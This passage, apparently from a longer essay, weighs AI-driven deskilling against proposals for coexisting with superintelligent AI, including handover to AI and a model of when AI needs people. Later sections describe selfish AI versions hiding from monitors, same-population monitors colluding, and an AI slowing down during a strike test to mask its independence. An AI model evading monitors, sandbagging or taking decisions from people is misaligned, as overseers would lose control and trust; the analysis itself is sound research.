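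*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines a learning platform that sets both supervised and unsupervised questions. It reports that after ChatGPT's release, students did worse on word problems when supervised and apparently better when unsupervised. Word problems are easy to paste into a chatbot. Cheating during the test can't explain the supervised decline, but the comparison is between years, so other changes in schools could have contributed.

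Tutors that hold back answers seem to work better, though the evidence is thin. *Beyond Access* (2026) describes an undergraduate statistics course in which students who used a guided chatbot averaged 70% in the final exam, against 56% both for those with an unrestricted chatbot and for those with none. The groups were so small that chance could explain the difference. In a larger trial in Fan's review, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and advised them, but never did the task for them. They improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures, a very large effect.

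People who are given a good tutor won't necessarily use it as one. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) mentions a study in which long-term access to Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the educational charity Khan Academy, did not automatically lead to much tutoring. The paper concludes that chatbots can teach under the right conditions, but that few studies test whether the learning lasts and carries over to new problems.

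### Doctors who already had the skill

Unlike students, experienced workers have already learned to do what the AI does for them, so the worry is that they will lose the skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible polyps in colonoscopy video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that in the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the software, or about 60 fewer patients per 1,000.

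The study compared two periods, and doctors did not switch to AI at random, so the patients or the workload might also have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone.

A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the AI system GI Genius. The figures show how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

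| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software. They seemed to keep some of the gain afterwards, but it disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients. So the software neither taught them anything measurable nor made them worse.

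The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to allow a drop of nearly a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp, which would overlap with the Polish result. Also, the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether. Someone who expects a machine to point things out may look less carefully on the days it is off, and recover once it has gone for good. Such a lapse of attention would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

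Experience may also protect people. Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If that holds more widely, Wexcombe's retired doctors could have worked beside the AI for years without losing much skill, and people Tomas's age are most at risk.

### Reliance in ordinary conversations

Outside experiments, where researchers choose the tasks, people also bring decisions about their own lives to AI. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation for whether it might distort the user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over actions that ought to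 express their values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them with little or no change and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

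The researchers also rated reliance on a scale from none, where AI is one resource among many, to severe, where someone says they can't get through the day without it. The harms they were looking for were more common when reliance was greater. But they only saw single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether anyone was becoming less able over time. A model's ratings of what might happen are also much weaker evidence than a test.

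Customers may not demand better help. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. People may like being told what to do, or they may only notice the harm later. Either way, an AI in Wexcombe that learned from the residents' approval could end up doing more and more of their thinking.

### What developers tell their models to do

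In the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. An October 2025 revision added a section against language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. On users' skills, the Spec has relied more on instructions. In one example, a developer has told an AI maths tutor to give hints. When the student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem,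 the tutor asks what a good first step would be.

Anthropic's rule covers more cases, because it applies to users who have no teacher to set the terms. It is also harder to follow, because Claude has to guess what someone would think on reflection, often from one message as short as "answer?". OpenAI's example is easier to check, but it protects only students whose teachers have thought about the problem.

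Reflection is also a weak test for Tomas because the AI has helped to shape his judgement. He may sincerely say that nobody needs geometry. The AI would learn more by asking him after he had spent a term doing some geometry himself. Adults can answer for themselves, but they need to know what they are losing. If Ruth's bookkeeper tells her once a year which jobs she can no longer do alone, she can decide which of those losses she minds.

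### Calculators and what they leave out

Many people would reply that losing an obsolete skill does no harm. Calculators made long division by hand unnecessary, and few adults miss it. A 1986 review of 79 studies by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally did at least as well with pencil and paper as those who didn't. The exception was the fourth grade, where heavy use seemed to hold back average pupils, who were still learning basic arithmetic.

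Sharma and colleagues similarly think that a sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation has lost a skill without being disempowered. They think losing a skill matters when people need it to see the world accurately, to judge what is important to them or to act on that judgement.

The reply works for many skills. Ruth shouldn't have to add up her takings by hand just to build character. But the reply works only if the replacement is there when people need it. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in celestial navigation in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite signals. Only some sailors need to know how to navigate by the stars, just as only some residents of Wexcombe need to know how to set a bone. But the town needs enough people who can do it, and they need regular practice.

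The reply also doesn't cover the ability to check the helper. A calculator does one narrow job reliably, and anyone who can estimate will notice if it gives 4,000 for 19 times 21. An AI that prescribes drugs can be wrong in ways that only a trained person would spot. Suppose, with invented figures, that it makes 100 serious prescribing errors a year, and a nurse catches 60 of them and 40 reach patients. A better version makes only 50, but by then the nurse has had so little practice that she catches five. Now 45 errors reach patients, even though the AI makes half as many as before.

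People need some abilities in order to learn others. A person can learn statistics without knowing long division, but will have trouble learning anything without being able to read or to keep trying for more than a minute when stuck. So the skipped problems in Liu and colleagues' first experiment would matter more than the wrong answers if the effect lasted and spread to other tasks, which nobody has yet shown. Even so, an agent protecting Tomas's capacity to develop should take more care to avoid weakening his patience than his long division.

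People also can't hand over working out what they care about and saying so. A neighbour can set Edda's broken arm, but only she can decide whether another ten years would be worth the operation. If she had let the AI write every difficult letter and settle every quarrel since she retired, she might find that decision much harder, and the AI could much more easily make it for her. Ruth can leave the tax tables to her bookkeeper for good, but she should still be able to see from her accounts that a second shop is losing money, and to know whether she wants to keep it open anyway.

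## Arrangements meant to protect both rights, and whether they would last

The AI in Wexcombe could give Tomas hints, make sure Ruth can still read her own accounts and let Edda go home, then stop doing all three next year. Several writers have proposed broader arrangements for living with a far more capable agent, ranging from an AI that disappears to one that makes nearly every important decision. Each arrangement has to satisfy Refusal, Development and Care under Asymmetry, and something has to make it last.

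### Better rules, then nobody in charge

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 list of his positions, Yudkowsky wrote that he would like a friendly superintelligence to set up a world that runs on better rules, fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and disappear when nobody needed it any more. He wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf.

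Suppose the AI in Wexcombe makes three rules: no surgeon may operate on an adult who has refused, no lender may take a borrower's home, and everyone may see a doctor. It spends ten years training doctors and teachers, then switches itself off. Edda's refusal is final, and Tomas gets to treat patients because no machine will do it for him. The residents' care is less well protected. Rules prevent only the harms their author foresaw, so if a new disease arrives twenty years later, the residents will have to look for a cure that the AI might have found in an afternoon. They could also face a stronger agent again if a neighbouring town built an AI.

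Unlike gravity, a ban on forced surgery needs police to enforce it. If a machine stays behind to do the policing, the AI hasn't really gone. People also need to be able to change a rule that turns out badly, without being able to drop Edda's protection whenever she becomes unpopular. Constitutions deal with this by making some changes harder than others. Two-thirds majorities in the Bundestag and the Bundesrat can change most of Germany's Basic Law, but no majority can abolish its protection of human dignity.

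Yudkowsky said this was only his hope, and that he must not program it into an AI, which should act on what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. So the AI he wanted to build might never fade away. Hanson replied under the post that even a wish to follow everyone's wishes is still Yudkowsky's wish, and that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who volunteers to split a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it. That is true, but other people might still want a say in who builds the AI.

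### Communities that people can leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that people differ too much for one way of life to suit them all. He proposed a framework in which people could form any community they liked, however strict its rules, provided that members could leave. The framework would allow both a city of people with implants and a village without them. A powerful AI would only have to stop communities from attacking each other or holding anyone captive.

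This protects refusal well because people who decline implants can live among others who decline them, where daily life requires only what unaugmented people can do. But the right to leave is of little use to people who have nowhere else to live. Communities in Nozick's framework may turn newcomers away, so if every other town requires an implant, Ruth may leave Wexcombe but can't settle anywhere else without one. Departures also affect the people who stay. If 3% of the town's 6,000 residents moved out each year and births matched deaths, about 3,260 would remain after twenty years, perhaps too few to staff a hospital.

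Nozick admitted that children are a difficult case. Somebody has to make sure they learn about other communities, and their own community may think it important that they don't. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because two of the three children in the case had not given their own views.

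Tomas is the same age. To have a real choice at eighteen, he needs schooling that other towns recognise, some time living in one of them, and enough money for the first few months. A girl born in the augmented city may have less choice than he does. If her parents altered her genes before birth, she could move to Wexcombe but probably couldn't become unaugmented.

The framework doesn't guarantee care for anyone, so Edda's treatment would depend on what her town provides. The framework also needs a guardian stronger than any community. Residents may leave a town that treats them badly, but they can't leave the guardian, so they still face the problem of domination.

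### A mother's care

Mohseni reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued that AI will replace humans unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with this framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

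Hinton's comparison works best for Care, since no good mother would stand by while Ruth lost her house. Li's objection is strongest on Refusal. A baby can get its mother up at night but can't refuse a vaccination, and an AI that treated Edda like a baby would operate on her despite her refusal. Hinton could reply that mothers also have grown-up children. A woman whose adult daughter refuses surgery may beg her to reconsider and then drive her home, which is close to what the AI owes Edda. On Development, a good mother wants her child to learn to walk even though the child will fall. But she can step back once the child has grown up, while the AI would never reach a point where it could do the same.

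A baby controls its mother mainly because she can hardly bear to hear it cry, and even that can fail. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has described how huge numbers of mothers in eighteenth-century Europe, many of them very poor, left their babies at foundling hospitals. An AI's attachment to people would have to survive the kind of pressures that broke many mothers' attachment to their babies, or at least stopped them from acting on it.

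### Handing decisions to virtuous machines

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would give the most capable machines much more power. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs under that name, wrote the post as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, which published it as a personal guest post. Its argument is roughly as follows:

1. Developers could in principle give AIs far more compassion and honesty than evolution gave humans.
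2. Superintelligent AIs would be better at difficult decisions, such as how to divide up resources in space.
3. Technology will change so fast that people can't make some of these decisions in time.
4. People have a long record of terrible moral mistakes and often ignore good moral advice, so AIs that only advised them would not prevent enough mistakes.
5. So AIs that reflect carefully on morality should eventually make most high-stakes decisions.

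The handover would come only after people had strong evidence that the AIs weren't scheming. The AIs would also need stable preferences and a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. They would have to be good at philosophy and willing to change their values in response to arguments.

It would be hard to check whether an AI is good at philosophy, because philosophers who disagree about the answers can't easily grade its answers. In the sequel, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein gives about a 60% chance that anyone could, even in principle, build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. A reader on Forethought's site raised a separate worry, that whoever can rewrite the AIs' values could use them to take control of every institution at once. The original post suggests requiring several companies' AIs to agree on a plan before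 anyone hands over power, but this would help only if no one could tamper with all of those AIs.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people shouldn't keep a veto, because a beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would make him play worse. But chess players agree on what counts as winning. Edda and the AI could agree on every medical fact and still want different things from the years she has left, and she is the one who will live them. The comparison works better for decisions about distant galaxies than for decisions about her body.

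The post proposes a compromise that could protect her. Humans would keep full control of the solar system, and AIs would decide how to use almost everything else. Wexcombe could then refuse implants and run its own school. But the post also argues that handing over power could benefit billions of digital minds for every human who loses a say. If comparing those numbers is enough to justify the handover, the same reasoning could also justify AIs taking the solar system whenever they found a better use for it.

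An AI that will reconsider any of its values can't guarantee that it will always respect a refusal, because an argument might convince it not to. The post recommends making an early handover reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. This would work only if the AIs obeyed the result.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* takes a position between advice and handover. People would defer to AIs on reducing the risks from powerful AI, but would keep control of long-term decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth. In Wexcombe, the AI might run the town's cyber defences while the residents set the rules for loans and lessons. This division could be hard to maintain, since almost any loan rule has some effect on security, however slight.

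### Refusing to hand over

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, rejects handover altogether. *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, is adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard the month before and carries a note that the views are his own. Ball describes a widespread belief in the AI industry that humans will inevitably stop being the main force in world affairs. In his example, AI systems run a company better than people can, so its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. Each decision to delegate makes sense, and no machine rebels, but if companies everywhere do the same, people lose effective control of the economy.

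In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes similar resignation in San Francisco and quotes someone at a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. He didn't want this but saw no alternative. Others in the industry deny holding such views. *Being Against Handoverism*, a blog post from December 2026, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

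Ball gives two reasons why humans should stay in charge. One is that they built civilisation and are the stewards of what they inherited. The other is that people have the right to choose their own path even if they are not the wisest, just as nobody loses her standing as a citizen because her neighbour has better judgement. The second reason is stronger, because Tomas should have a say in what happens to him even though he has built very little of civilisation.

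In Wexcombe, Ball's view would probably mean that the AI advises and the residents decide. That suits Refusal and Development, since he wants people to use AI to ask bolder questions and become "a man expanded" without becoming transhuman. But Care could suffer if a human board ran the hospital and sometimes overruled a correct diagnosis, because patients who might have lived would die. The residents could reasonably accept some of that risk to keep control, but they should know how large it is.

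Making this arrangement last is harder. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* criticizes Ball for relying mostly on incentives and restrictions, including limiting information about AI to a trusted few, and for giving no compelling account of what human primacy is for. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball admitted that if autonomous companies start to outcompete human ones, many basic liberal principles might have to be abandoned. He also pointed out that AI has displaced people more slowly than those who expect it to sideline humans would have predicted.

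*Being Against Handoverism* concludes that the proposals for keeping humans in charge alongside superintelligence are either worse than handover or too unstable to last. It also concludes that the only plan that avoids both problems is not to build superintelligence.

### Good intentions and what holds them in place

A well-disposed AI could carry out any of these arrangements. The table separates what it would do from what would keep it doing so.

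| Arrangement | What a well-disposed AI would do | What would keep it doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Better rules | Write the rules, train people to manage without it and shut down | Its own motives until it shuts down; after that it can't go back on its word |
| Separate communities | Protect borders and the right to leave | The communities, if together they can resist it |
| A mother's care | Protect people, and accept the decisions of adults | An attachment that its makers gave it |
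| Handover | Make the largest decisions and keep listening to arguments | Its virtue, and a legal way to reverse the handover if it obeys the law |
| Human primacy | Advise people and carry out their decisions | People's refusal to delegate, for as long as they can afford it |

Most entries in the last column depend on either the AI's motives or people's leverage over it. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope that leverage will be enough because AI will keep needing people.

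### How long needing each other protects people

Mohseni tests that hope with a mathematical model. In biology, a mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. The argument has four premises:

1. The relationship between humans and AI is a mutualism only while humans are better off than they were before AI.
2. Humans stay better off only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI is sufficiently aligned with them, meaning that it cares enough about how they fare.
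3. Humans lose their leverage as AI becomes more capable.
4. AI stays aligned only while something reliably penalises misaligned versions of it.

So a lasting mutualism eventually requires aligned AI and reliable penalties. Mohseni derives the second and fourth premises within the model but assumes the third.

The model has one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, and the AI keeps 1 − x. The AI produces κ units of whatever it wants from each unit of resources, as long as humans get at least the share they need to keep working and maintaining things. If they get less, it produces only a fraction θ of that. So θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can do nothing without people to 1 if it doesn't need them. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is human productivity, which was 1 before AI.

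Suppose AI makes people four times as productive, so that s is 4. Before AI, they had all the resources and a payoff of 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632. They now reach the same payoff with a quarter of the resources, since 4 × 0.25 = 1. An AI that doesn't care about people compares two outcomes:

without people: κθ

with people: κ(1 − x)

The AI gains from cooperating only if x, the share of resources it gives people, is less than 1 − θ. People need 25%, so both sides can benefit when θ is 0.6, because the AI can give up anything less than 40% and still gain. When θ is 0.8, it gains only if it gives people less than 20%, which is too little for them. This is the first part of Theorem 1. Capability κ cancels out of the condition, so a highly capable AI that can't run a power station without people is a safer partner than a less capable one that can.

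Humans may not benefit even when both sides could. Suppose the AI depends completely on people, but they need only 10% of the resources to keep working, and a breakdown in relations would leave them with half the payoff they had before AI. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power would offer them barely more than that 10%. Their payoff would be 0.33, about half their old one, and they would accept because refusing would leave them with 0.316. In Wexcombe, the AI could pay its repair crew just enough to keep them turning up.

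People also have leverage if they can harm the AI when negotiations fail. The second part of Theorem 1 adds this harm, γ, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. A fully independent AI will then leave people as well off as before only if γ is greater than the share they need. Suppose people could destroy 20 units of its output. If it can produce 50 units, γ is 0.4, which is more than the 0.25 they need. If it can produce 200, γ is 0.1, and the threat no longer protects them. Mohseni points out that a relationship based only on threats isn't a mutualism, since the AI would be better off without people.

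Several of the model's assumptions could be wrong. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, has more bargaining power, suffers relatively less from conflict and can inflict greater losses on people. But if the economy keeps creating tasks that only humans can do, AI may continue to need them. An AI that could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people could also leave them alone, which would end the mutualism but leave people no worse off than before.

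### How much the AI would have to care

Once AI no longer needs people, only its concern for them can keep the relationship good for both. The model gives it a weight of α on the human payoff and 1 − α on its own goals. To keep people as well off as before, α has to be at least

κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

where x_h is the share people need and b_H is their payoff before AI. With x_h at 0.25 and b_H at 0.632, the minimum is about 0.80 when κ is 10 and 0.975 when κ is 100. The figures depend on how one measures the two payoffs, so only the trend means anything. As the AI finds more uses for each unit of resources, it has to care about people more and more to leave them any.

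The trend depends on what Mohseni calls insatiable goals. If the AI eventually has enough, or if people's productivity grows as fast as the AI's, the required concern stays below a limit short of perfect alignment. Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that an AI with limited goals would need few resources to satisfy people who care only about consumption. But people who also want to be able to correct the AI need it to care enough to accept correction, even if its goals are limited. The residents of Wexcombe are in that position, because being well fed would not give them a right to refuse anything.

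The model measures welfare, not rights, so its results need to be adjusted somewhat for the two rights. An AI that wanted nothing from Edda could leave her brain alone without losing anything. It could also share medical knowledge and still have it. Protecting development would probably require the AI to give up more. The hospital treats fewer people per hour if it leaves some patients to Tomas and other learners, and the market trades more slowly if it keeps its contracts simple. An AI that cared slightly about people might therefore respect their refusals for a long time while gradually leaving them nothing difficult to do.

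### Why caring AIs might die out

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so any arrangement that relies on caring systems also needs those systems to survive. Mohseni supposes that versions of an AI spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A caring version that gives people 25% of its resources then grows more slowly than a selfish one that gives nothing, unless the selfish one's expected penalty is at least 25% of its resources. If monitors catch the selfish version 80% of the time and take half its resources, the expected penalty is 40%, and it dies out. If it learns to hide and they catch it only 40% of the time, the expected penalty falls to 20%, and it spreads.

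If the monitors are AIs from the same population, selfish versions take over from the caring ones once they are common enough, because too many of the monitors are then selfish too. With the first set of figures, this happens when selfish versions exceed 37.5% of the population, and below that level they die out. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside that population.

This is a serious problem for Hinton's comparison. Evolution favoured mothers who cared for their babies because the babies carried their genes, but a machine doesn't leave more copies of itself by caring for humans. Developers and customers would have to favour caring machines and retire the rest. They might choose badly if people prefer machines that leave them less to do, as users did when rating the AI assistants.

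Very unequal partners can stay together in nature, which offers some hope, but the partnership can end when the stronger partner finds a replacement. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, the parts of a cell that usually supply its energy, after it acquired another way to do one of their essential jobs. Domesticated species last while their owners want them, and on their owners' terms. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after farmers bought tractors.

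### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, think and take part. If AI takes over those roles, that reason for serving people disappears. This could happen without a hostile machine or a sudden advance, as each organisation replaces people for its own reasons. Richer AI-run companies might then influence governments and culture, which would make the loss harder to reverse.

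Governments funded mainly by oil revenue give a rough idea of how this could work. Many political scientists think such governments tend to answer less to their citizens because they don't need to tax them, though others dispute how strong the effect is. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found large amounts of oil in 1969 and has remained a democracy since, which suggests that institutions can outlast one of the reasons for them. But Norway still needs its people's work and taxes, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither.

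*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress alongside gradual human disempowerment. Wars, shortages or public anger could interrupt that progress and give people time to rebuild their institutions. Ball's point about slow displacement also counts somewhat against *Gradual Disempowerment*, although a gradual process should look slow at first.

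Bentham's Bulldog accepts that humans may lose control this way, but would welcome it if the AIs that gained control were virtuous. A reader on Forethought's site adds that most people already have almost no influence over society's largest questions, and could have more freedom in their own lives under a benevolent AI emperor. Edda may care much more about refusing surgery than about monetary policy, but her right to refuse would then depend on the emperor's goodwill.

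### Making promises while they can still be kept

Suppose the town of Wexcombe and its AI each get 10 units a year. An upgrade that made the AI much more independent could let them produce 100 between them, but the AI would then need to give the town only 5. Knowing this, the residents stop the upgrade, even though both sides would be better off if it went ahead and the town got 20. The AI might sincerely promise the town 20 units today, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it no longer needed the town.

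Mohseni recommends creating ways to bind AI to future terms while people can still halt its development. The town has to bargain for those terms, and it would get worse ones later. Enforcement also has to work against an agent that may eventually be cleverer than its enforcers, so ordinary law may not be enough. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed letting AIs own property and make contracts so that they gain from peaceful trade, but those gains shrink as the AIs stop needing people. If a second AI enforces the contract, the residents have to rely on that AI's motives instead.

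Leverage also has to belong to the people it is supposed to protect. If Wexcombe and the next town both offer the AI repair crews, each will undercut the other until neither gains anything from the deal, however badly the AI needs repairs. The towns would do better to negotiate together. Control over computer chips can also provide leverage, but only to whoever controls them. If that is a distant chip company, everyone else's right to refuse depends on the company's goodwill and is not very secure.

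Mohseni also recommends tracking how much AI still needs people, as well as how capable it is. Wexcombe's residents could measure this need by striking for one weekend a year. They would stop repairing the AI's machines and supplying its power, and see how far its output fell. If it fell by 60% one year and only 15% a few years later, they would know their bargaining position had weakened a lot. But if the AI expected them to halt its development as soon as it could manage without them, it would have a reason to work slowly during the strike, even if it meant them well. The residents should therefore have outside engineers check which repairs the AI could already do alone, and weigh evidence of its motives before deciding whether to halt its development.
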